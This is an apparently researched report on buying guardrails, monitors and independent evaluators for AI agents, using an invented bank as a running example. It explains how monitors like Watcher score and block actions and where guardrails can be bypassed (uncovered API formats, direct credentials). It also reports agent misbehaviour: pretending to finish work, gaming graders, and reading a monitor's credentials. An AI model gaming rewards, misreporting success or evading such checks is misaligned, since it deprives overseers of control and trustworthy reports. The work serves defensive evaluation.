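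Cedar also gives identical requests the same answer. This makes the gateway predictable, but a rule that checks one call at a time would approve ten separate $40 refunds if it approved the first. To prevent this, the bank has to keep a running total somewhere the agent can't change it, most naturally in the refund system.

### Monitoring what an agent does over time

Another way to catch the ten refunds is to look at the whole session. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, launched a monitoring product called Watcher in February 2026 (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). Watcher was designed for coding agents, so a bank could most easily use it with its own programmers' agents. To monitor the customer-service agent, the bank would have to connect that agent to Watcher through Apollo's software kit.

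Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how Watcher decides whether to block an action. It first applies fixed rules, such as approving actions that only read data. In Apollo's own coding work, these rules settled 55% of actions. A fast, cheap model examines the rest and passes any doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model, which scores them from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand, either by refusing it outright or by asking the user what to do.

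The score measures how far the agent has slipped out of its user's control. An agent that reads a password file it doesn't need for its task scores a 5, even if nothing has leaked, because the next step could be much worse. A company can choose the score at which Watcher intervenes, and Apollo expects a bank's security team to choose a lower one than someone building a personal website. The bank can also set its own boundaries, for example by listing the systems that hold live customer data.

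Separate monitors review longer stretches of the session in the background. According to Apollo Research's technical guide *Watcher*, they look for patterns that no single action would reveal, such as an agent that drifts from its task or reports success without checking. They can add a suggestion to the agent's instructions, although this works less well once the agent has committed to a mistake. Because nobody is waiting for their answer, these monitors can use slower and more capable models, but they may notice the ten refunds only after several have gone through.

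Anthropic and OpenAI build similar checks into their coding agents. Apollo argues for a separate tool partly because these developers use their own models as monitors, which may share the agent's blind spots. In Apollo's experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. This is a good argument for mixing models, but Watcher's default settings only partly address the problem of shared blind spots. An OpenAI model does the first screening and a Claude model makes the final decision, so an agent from either company still has one monitor from the same company. Customers can choose other models.

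A different kind of monitor learns what is normal for a particular agent. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes a product from his company, Blue41, that profiles how an agent uses its data, tools and connections, then raises an alert when the agent makes an unfamiliar tool call or transfers data in an unusual way. This would suit the bank's agent, which repeats a few tasks. But the method needs a period of clean data to learn from. If a fraudster were already active during that period, the product could learn to treat the fraud as normal. A routine update to the model might also set off a string of false alarms.

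### Before release and after an incident

Other products work outside the path of live requests. Automated testing tools send an agent large numbers of hostile messages before the bank puts it into service. The developer has already tested the model, but couldn't have tested it with this bank's instructions, records and refund tool. Microsoft builds such tests into its platform and recommends repeating them while the agent is in use. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* shows how to use an outside testing tool on the cloud provider's guardrail, so the bank doesn't have to rely on Google's claims about how well it works. The bank should run these tests on invented accounts with no route to real ones, because a test can easily reach a real organisation, as Irregular's customers learned in 2026.

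Interpretability platforms are designed to explain why a model behaves as it does. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* introduces Silico, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A team can use these features to find unwanted behaviour and then make a targeted change to the model, according to Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*. Goodfire says one such approach costs about a ninetieth as much per intervention as using a second model as a judge.

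This work requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial model, the bank receives only text, so only the developer could use Silico on it. The bank could use Silico if it ran an open-weight model, but it is still a tool for researchers. *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, puts the price at $1,000 a month per user and says that research projects staffed by Goodfire can cost more than a million dollars.

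When something goes wrong, the bank needs to suspend the agent, revoke its access and find out which customers it affected. Incident-response tools and services help with this, but they depend on good records. Databricks gives a request and the guardrail's decision about it the same ID, so an investigator can match them. But if a guardrail blocks a message before it reaches the model, the message appears only in a separate usage record, so an investigator who checked only the main table of requests would miss any attack blocked this way. The developer can't do this work for the bank, although the bank may need its help to find out whether other companies received the same attack.

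### What the cloud providers already sell

Several of these products come from companies that also provide the platform. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank with a guardrail that blocks illegal investment advice. The services differ mainly in what they check and which agents they cover.

| Service | What it can check | Models and agents covered | A notable gap |
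|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Harmful content, banned topics and words, sensitive data, agreement with source documents or logical rules | Models on Amazon's platform and elsewhere | Doesn't check the model's written reasoning |
| Google Model Armor | Harmful content, attacks, sensitive data, malicious links | Models on Google's platform and elsewhere | Checks each message without the earlier conversation |
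| Microsoft Foundry guardrails | User messages, tool calls, tool responses, final answers | Models that Microsoft sells through Azure, except audio models | Checks on tools are in preview and cover only agents built in Microsoft's own service |
| Databricks Unity AI Gateway | Personal data, unsafe content, attacks, invented facts, custom policies | Models that use the OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini interfaces | Doesn't check tool calls |

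The providers are also extending their services to one another's models. AWS will check text from OpenAI's and Google's models, so the same product can be both a platform control and a third-party tool. Model Armor is a platform control when it screens a Gemini model on Google Cloud, but a third-party tool when it screens an OpenAI model running somewhere else.

A bank that runs a single agent on a single cloud might therefore need little from an independent vendor. It can rent a filter and a permission gateway from the cloud provider, and it will have to write its own rules whichever supplier it chooses. A vendor that only fills a gap in the table could lose its market when the cloud provider closes that gap. Microsoft's checks on tool calls, for example, are in preview now but may not be for long.

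Rented controls may not work together. Microsoft says that on its platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the bank had a strict guardrail on the model and then gave its agent a narrower one, adding the second guardrail would reduce its protection. Microsoft's guide to the severity settings is confusing because it describes the setting that flags the most content as the "least restrictive". Google's service returns a verdict, and the software that requested it has to do the blocking. Microsoft also says that some of its data policies work only if the bank passes along a token that identifies the user. An outside tester would look for mistakes like these, but a competent team inside the bank could too.

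### Open-weight models

An outside tool matters more if the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, without a platform's classifiers or a developer watching for misuse. The model still refuses the requests its developer trained it to refuse. But if someone finds a way around this training, the developer can't fix the bank's copy. The bank has to learn of the problem and install a new version itself.

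According to NSS Labs, a company takes on more responsibility the further it moves from using a finished product. A company whose staff use a consumer chatbot mainly has to control what they type into it. If it builds on a model through a cloud platform, it also becomes responsible for the instructions, output filtering and tool permissions. If it adapts a model with its own data, it is also responsible for that data and for nearly all security while the model runs. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to look after the servers as well.

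The bank can replace the missing filters with a cloud provider's. Google's Model Armor, for example, works with models in other clouds or on a company's own premises, according to agentgateway. But the bank would then be sending its customers' messages to Google, and it may have chosen an open-weight model to keep them in-house. A guardrail that runs on the bank's own machines would avoid this, but its staff would have to maintain that too.

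### Several developers' models under one policy

Large companies often use more than one model. The bank might use one developer's model to answer customers, another's to write code and an open-weight model to summarise complaints. With only the developers' controls, it would have to set up its personal data policy in three systems and update all three whenever the policy changed. AWS says in promoting its guardrails that consistent safeguards become more important as a company adds models.

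A shared gateway lets the bank write the policy once. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many developers' models, can connect them to dozens of guardrails from companies such as CrowdStrike, Lakera and Microsoft. Its rules on which tools an agent may use work with several developers' formats. It can also detect requests that contain sensitive data and send them to a model on the bank's own premises, while sending the rest to a commercial one. A developer has little reason to build a feature that sends its customers' requests to a different model.

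The policy is uniform only if the tools cover every route. LiteLLM's connection to Lakera, for instance, checks one common chat format but not OpenAI's newer format, Anthropic's format or calls to tools. A programmer at the bank could switch to a newer interface and unknowingly bypass the guardrail.

When agents share a gateway, its failures can affect all of them. Databricks blocks a request if the judge crashes, takes too long or gives an answer that the software can't interpret. This is the safe choice for refunds, but a judge outage could stop every agent in the bank at once, including the one that freezes stolen cards. NSS Labs warns that systems under strain often do the opposite and let requests through unchecked. The bank has to decide for each tool whether to block or allow requests when the judge fails. A customer with a stolen card would probably want the agent to freeze it even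 without a check.

### What a deployer's tools can't reach

None of these products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because a deployer's guardrail checks only the deployer's own traffic. It has no effect on how the developer uses its models internally, or on a thief who copies the weights and runs the model without safeguards.

A third-party monitor can't change the developer's training either. Apollo Research, which makes Watcher, reports in *Reducing the risk* that reinforcement learning on production models makes them more inclined to pursue whatever they think their grader rewards, and it calls for outside evaluation of training runs to become standard. A monitor at the bank might catch an agent that pretends to have finished a job, but it can't remove the reason the agent learned to pretend, and the same habit will turn up at every other company that uses the model.

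Even inside the bank, a tool protects only the traffic that passes through it. AWS says its permission rules apply to calls routed through its gateway. An agent with its own password for the refund system can bypass the gateway, so the bank should give that password to the gateway alone. Employees' use of AI is harder to route, because someone in a hurry can paste a customer's file into a personal chatbot account, where none of the bank's controls apply. People tend to avoid controls that slow them down. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their organisation's security policies for AI code. Both companies sell security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

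### Delay, cost and another party with the data

Every additional check takes time, and Databricks allows up to 30 seconds for each one. Blocking checks run at the same time, followed by any check that masks personal data. This sequence can run both before and after the model answers, so in the worst case a customer could wait nearly two minutes for the checks alone. They would normally finish much sooner, but the bank has to plan for long waits.

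Apollo reports that its Watcher tool adds 3–5% to the cost of running a coding agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version adds 1–3% to the cost but 8–12% to the time. These figures come from coding sessions, where rules can approve most actions immediately. In a short conversation about a late fee, the agent does much less work, so a check of the same length would add a larger percentage to the time.

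The bank also gives another organisation access to sensitive material. In the hosted version of Watcher, Apollo's cloud stores and grades the sessions. A bank can run the system on its own servers instead, but the default graders are models from outside companies. Parts of each session therefore still leave the bank unless it pays for a version that uses its own models. Google says Model Armor discards text after checking it, unless the customer turns on logging.

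Logging can expose the data that guardrails are meant to protect. AWS warns that if a bank turns on Amazon's log of model requests, the content its guardrail blocked appears there as plain text. The guardrail could stop a customer's account number from reaching the model while the log keeps a readable copy. The bank can turn the log off, but it would then have less information for investigating an incident. A monitoring system can also become a target, as OpenAI found when its agents read the credentials for the tool meant to monitor its systems.

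## How well do third-party guardrails work?

Because a guardrail adds delay, cost and another company with access to customers' data, the bank needs to know what it would get in return. Vendors often answer with a single accuracy figure, but the bank needs four measurements:

- the detection rate, which is the share of attacks or harmful messages that the guardrail catches
- the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags
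- the delay it adds to each request
- how these three figures change on the bank's own traffic

A stricter guardrail usually catches more but also raises more false alarms. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had language models judge 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take. Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of the 560 actions it should have blocked and flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 let through only 21 but flagged 76 harmless actions, about a fifth of them. Someone who compared only detection rates would choose the older model and overlook its false alarms.

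Guardrails also vary widely in how much delay they add. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured about 0.05 seconds per check for one vendor's service and nearly a second for GPT-4o acting as a judge.

### Why most alarms are false

In a made-up example, the bank's agent receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it catches 95 attacks, misses 5, and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The bank's staff get about 10,000 alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real.

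A better detection rate would barely help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise the same 9,999 false alarms. The false positive rate matters much more. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 21,998 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.6% | 5,999 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
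| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Three of these rates come from a real test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on one set of harmless messages. The rates might be higher or lower on a bank's messages.

Attacks make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic, which can make a guardrail look much more useful than it is. On a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests, 99% of the invented detector's alarms would be correct. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that 73% of a guardrail's alarms were correct on a small hand-written test set, and cautions that the figure doesn't describe real traffic.

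Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less informative. The invented detector is 99% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, since it would miss only the 100 attacks. *DecipherGuard* (2025) criticises accuracy and the common F1 score for hiding the trade-off between attacks stopped and false alarms.

Low false positive rates are also hard to prove. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested its own guardrail on 110 harmless cases and got no false alarms, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 2.7%. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Few public tests are that large, though the invented bank receives that many messages in under an hour.

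### The bank's own traffic

The bank can use those messages in a trial where the guardrail raises alarms but doesn't block anything. Attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, so the share of messages flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate. To measure the detection rate, the bank has to send realistic attacks of its own to a test copy of the agent, because nobody knows which attacks the guardrail missed in the trial.

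A guardrail that works well elsewhere may not work well at the bank. Yang's rule engine, a set of 174 text patterns, missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections, one of which the engine's developers had used to tune it. It missed 53% in a third collection, which dealt with cloud systems and other subjects the rules didn't cover.

The documents an agent fetches can also change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compared guardrails' verdicts with and without such documents. When GPT-oss-20B checked replies, adding documents changed its verdict in about 15% of cases. Where the researchers knew the correct verdict, most of the changes were from right to wrong. The bank's agent fetches records for almost every customer, so a test that used questions alone would miss this problem.

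A test may also leave out the harm that worries the bank most. Another harm that a general filter would miss is inaccurate financial guidance that sounds plausible, according to *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion article by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski for the privacy association IAPP. The three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with an interest in the argument, but the bank can easily check it by writing twenty such answers and seeing how many get through.

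Testing a guardrail once before buying it isn't enough, especially if it runs on another company's model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge but got an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In most of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field in the record of each call. Versions of the same model can behave very differently, as the two versions of Sonnet did.

### What a second filter adds

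Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this comparison to AI safety and examines whether the layers have holes in different places.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, and only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both, which is still fewer than the 10% that would get past a single filter.

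Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula. If the filters miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that escapes both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two filters each have a 10% miss rate, their combined miss rate is 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5% when ρ is about 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

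Yang's measurements are close to the middle case. Two Claude models, acting as judges, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both models missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks. If two vendors train on the same public collections of known attacks, both products may miss an attack unlike anything in those collections. Training on different data only partly solves this, since some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' shared failure, depending on the method.

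Pairing judges from different developers didn't clearly help either. Yang found no advantage once records confirmed which models had answered. This weakens Apollo's case for mixing models in its Watcher tool, although Yang tested judges on single actions and Watcher reviews whole coding sessions.

Pairing one of the Claude judges with a different kind of check, a rule engine, worked much better. The rule engine alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, about what independent failures would produce. The rules match patterns in the text, so they don't share a language model's weaknesses. A bank that already has a language-model filter might therefore gain more from a permission gateway with well-written rules than from a second filter. The rules would have to cover the bank's own tools, as the 53% miss rate shows.

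A filter's performance on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. An extra set of rules cut the engine's miss rate by a fifth, but the improved engine caught none of the dangerous actions that both the old engine and a panel of three judges had missed.

False alarms also add up. If two filters each flag 1% of harmless requests, and either can block a request, together they flag up to 2%, or about 20,000 a day in the invented case. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and found that the stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the safeguards' separate results. They used prompts that are hard for filters to classify, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals, but a buyer who adds up separate test results could still underestimate how many harmless requests the stack will refuse.

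### Specialised detectors against general models

A bank can buy a detector built to catch harmful messages or ask a general-purpose model to check each one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two approaches in a benchmark called BELLS, using 990 plain prompts, from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. All three researchers work or have worked at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

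General models did much better than specialised guardrails on the benchmark. GPT-4 caught every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard caught 63% and two other specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 10% for Lakera Guard and 19% for NVIDIA's NeMo. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard did detect many known jailbreaks, so they seem to detect the usual form of an attack rather than dangerous content. The benchmark's main results table may have swapped the labels for direct and disguised prompts, because its detection figures for disguised prompts closely match the separate results for direct ones.

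BELLS also found that models often answer requests they would call harmful if asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large with more than half. A separate check can therefore catch some harmful requests that the agent would answer, even if both use the same model.

The follow-up benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), found more mixed results. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, delay and cost. None of the three researchers is a guardrail vendor, and AISI supported the work with a grant. The table shows some of the results.

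| Task and system | Type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests: gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks: Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection: Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |
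| Prompt injection: PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

On plainly harmful requests, the best specialised filters had caught up with the general models and were about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, the general models usually raised fewer false alarms. On prompt injection, the trick used in the fraudster's "proof of payment", two specialised detectors beat every general model, and no general model caught more than 69% of the injections. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues had asked them to look for harm rather than injected instructions.

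The harmless prompts in that test put innocent requests inside jailbreaks, so Lakera Guard's 81.9% doesn't mean that it would block four in five ordinary customers. Waibl and colleagues count these prompts as harmless, but a vendor could reasonably reply that disguising even an innocent request warrants a second look. The bank would have to choose between these views before using the score.

Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test used only 300 harmless requests. The true rate could be as high as about 1%, enough to produce the 10,000 false alarms in the invented case.

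Waibl and colleagues also found that a benchmark can easily favour one product. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. They suspected that it was recognising the style of another Mistral model, which had written some of the test prompts. After they reworded those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little.

### Tests with working agents

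Neither BELLS benchmark covers agents, and a guardrail that works well on chat can work poorly on agents' actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested guardrails on individual tool calls. Llama Guard 3, built for chat, scored between 15 and 86 out of 100, depending on the test set and the measure. *ToolSafe* also introduced its own guardrail for tool calls, TS-Guard, which never scored below 84.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) found that agents without a guardrail made unsafe tool calls 10.6% of the time. Adding a guardrail that checked only the agent's text raised the unsafe rate for financial transactions from 4.5% to 6.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, checking the text worked better than checking the proposed action, apparently because Claude rarely acts after refusing in words. The bank would therefore have to test the guardrail with the model it uses.

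A guardrail can also make an agent safe by stopping it from doing anything. *StepGuard* (2026) accounts for this by running each guardrail inside a working agent and measuring both the harm that gets through and the harmless tasks the agent completes. The test designs in all three of these studies are worth copying, but the researchers in each were testing their own guardrail, so its lead over the others is weaker evidence than a result from BELLS-O.

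Results for agents also depend on what happens when a guardrail refers a case to a person. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all 47 and 9.8% if none are stopped. A bank whose staff approve hundreds of refunds a day should expect a rate between the two.

### Why vendors' figures don't compare

According to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, vendors routinely claim to detect attacks with 95–98% accuracy. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from doubts about these claims, but its reasons for doubting them are sound. Vendors often test on public collections of well-known attacks, which a competent guardrail should catch, and even a vendor that hasn't trained on a benchmark has probably made sure its product does well on it. Customers who try to run their own tests often ask the vendor how to run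 them.

Two vendors can therefore both report 97% after testing against different attacks at different levels of strictness. A vendor may also have tuned its product for the test. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a competing product, notes that one of Lakera's headline figures comes from Lakera's own benchmark, with the guardrail tuned for each customer. A new customer wouldn't get that result before tuning.

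Outside benchmarks can mislead too if few products take part. IBM Research reports in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which was built by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. But Mariaccia and colleagues note that GuardBench mainly covered versions of Granite, Llama Guard and a few other models. With so many entries from one company, six places in the top ten is less impressive than it sounds. Granite Guardian may still be good, since a later version caught 93% of harmful requests in BELLS-O with a false positive rate below 1%.

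### NSS Labs and other testing programmes

Several companies are trying to replace vendors' claims with common tests. In March 2026, NSS Labs announced a programme to test guardrail products, with the test-equipment company Keysight as lead partner, and said that nobody had yet validated such products through standardised independent testing (NSS Labs, 2026). F5, AWS and Microsoft supported its white papers, and all three sell the kind of guardrails it plans to test. Microsoft described the guidance in the white papers as vendor-neutral (Knowles, 2026).

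The test method NSS Labs (2026) published on 28 April covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, tool use, logging and latency. It requires hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and vendors don't see all the test cases beforehand, which makes it harder to tune a product for the test. NSS Labs also plans to test how products perform under stress, which few academic benchmarks measure.

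However, NSS Labs tests each product only on the features that its vendor documents, and doesn't name an overall winner. That is fair to a vendor that sells only an input filter, but buyers will have to check which tests were run on each product before comparing scores. The announcement also contains no results, so the programme isn't yet evidence that any guardrail works.

SecureIQLab, a rival, has a similar plan. Its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 test scenarios, eight of them for false positives, with results due in August. SecureIQLab separately tested 12 products that protect websites. Nine stopped every prompt injection it tried, and the worst scored 35%. A buyer could use these results to rule out the worst products, but not to choose among the nine with perfect scores.

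Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists 17 products, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and F5. On 20 November 2026, it still marked its own laboratory results for these products as "pending".

### The missing comparison

The bank's platform already has filters, so the bank needs to know what an outside tool would catch that those filters miss. A direct test would run the same agent on the same platform, with its usual controls on, and send it the same attacks and ordinary requests with and without the tool. No public study appears to have done this, so the central claim for these products, that they add protection to what the platform provides, is untested.

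Some studies come close to measuring what a guardrail adds to a system that already has one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, but did not test them in combination. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured the effect of adding a filter to a model. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered fell from 73% to 2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 11% on a set of harmless questions meant to catch overcautious systems. But the model had no external filter to begin with, so almost anything the new one caught counted as a gain. LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails* describes a way to assess a system before and after adding guardrails, but it also starts from a system without any.

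The developers' secrecy explains only part of the gap. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test large AI companies' internal filters because outsiders can't access them separately. But a tester could still see what an added tool changes without separating the platform's filter from its model. The tester would need the developer's permission, since a burst of attacks from one account might get it closed.

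The test would also have to be large. Suppose it used 200 attacks, the platform stopped 190, and the tool caught 5 of the other 10. The tool's true catch rate on attacks that get past the platform could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, even though the tool might have caught 95% of the 200 on its own. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many attacks. NSS Labs' hundreds of thousands of variations would be more than enough if it ran them with the platform's own controls switched on.

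### Is an imperfect filter still worth having?

Determined attackers get past guardrails more often than fixed test sets suggest. Supporters of guardrails can still argue that a filter makes attacks slower and more expensive, and leaves a record of failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and 19 of them leave a record. An attacker who learned from each refusal would need fewer attempts.

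Those records are useful even with 10,000 alarms a day, because the bank knows which customer sent each message. Suppose the million requests in the invented example come from 200,000 customers who send five each, and 20 of the customers are attackers. If staff investigate only accounts with at least three alarms, they will review about 22 accounts a day, of which about 20 will belong to attackers. This works with the same detector because it rarely flags the same honest customer three times.

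In practice they would do so more often than this calculation assumes, because it treats each false alarm as independent. A customer who writes in an unusual way might set off the detector with every message. The bank can measure how often this happens by counting repeat alarms in its trial. The method also works only if the guardrail logs what it blocks and the bank can link the log to its customers. SecureIQLab's test plan deducts points from products that block an attack without logging it.

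Extra effort deters attackers less when they stand to gain more. A fraudster after a $40 refund may give up after a few refusals, and the bank can bear the loss if he doesn't. A filter that stops 95% of attempts is much less reassuring when one success could expose every customer's records, so the bank would do better to rely on permissions that prevent the agent from accessing those records.

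## How independent are outside evaluators and vendors?

The bank can check its own permissions and run its own trial of a guardrail. For what goes on inside the developer, it has to rely on somebody else's report, and the value of that report depends partly on how free its writer was. An outsider can test that freedom by asking five questions:

- who chose the checker
- who pays for the work
- what the checker may see
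- what it may publish
- whether a bad finding can stop anything

These questions became pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Six days later, more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say a developer should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or base their pay on their findings. They also want each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff.

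### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* say this threatens evaluators' independence, since an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back.

Evaluators can test a released model without an invitation, either through the service that customers use or, if the weights are public, on their own computers. METR's *Featured Research* lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, while nearly all its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models appears as a partnership. But an uninvited evaluator can see only what the model does, not how the developer trained it or whether staff ignored a warning.

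According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as credits for using its models, and some decline it. Payment never depends on the results. This meets the open letter's condition on fees, though an evaluator that relies on repeat work still has a reason to stay on good terms with its client.

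METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. According to its donation page, it also refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, or gifts made at their direction. It still raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept free access and tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for model use) from the developers it assesses. OpenAI would count such credits as compensation, though METR does not. With its donor funding, METR could probably pay for its own usage if a company withdrew the credits, but a smaller evaluator might not be able to.

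Accenture, a consulting company, is a harder case. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. The open letter would rule that out. Anthropic's own test, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is looser on this point. It calls for evaluators to hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to pass that test easily, but it still has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

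### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator at the lowest level does a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report on these terms, and Anthropic will consider widening them afterwards. An evaluator at the middle level receives more information and can publish without approval. The highest level adds employee-like access, which only METR had.

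Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff may not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

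Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic's new arrangement, which gives six independent researchers employee-level access, is a large increase on earlier work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Anthropic compares the new arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the biggest banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners,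 while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings.

The ban on discussing architecture could matter more than the headcount. Much of today's monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and models with some new designs might do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that its monitors had become less useful but not be allowed to find out why. Anthropic says it excludes these details because they carry a high risk of leaking, and they are certainly among the facts a competitor would most want.

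### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI then made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the AI research nonprofit Transluce on 16 November. The terms of these agreements differ considerably.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for covertly working against their developer, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on the other claims.

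METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after training.

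Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to study the insides of models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to make improvements, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be valuable, but a bank looking for an outside opinion of OpenAI shouldn't count it as one.

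Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits its access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically impractical, insecure or a risk to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

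### Is this what Altman promised?

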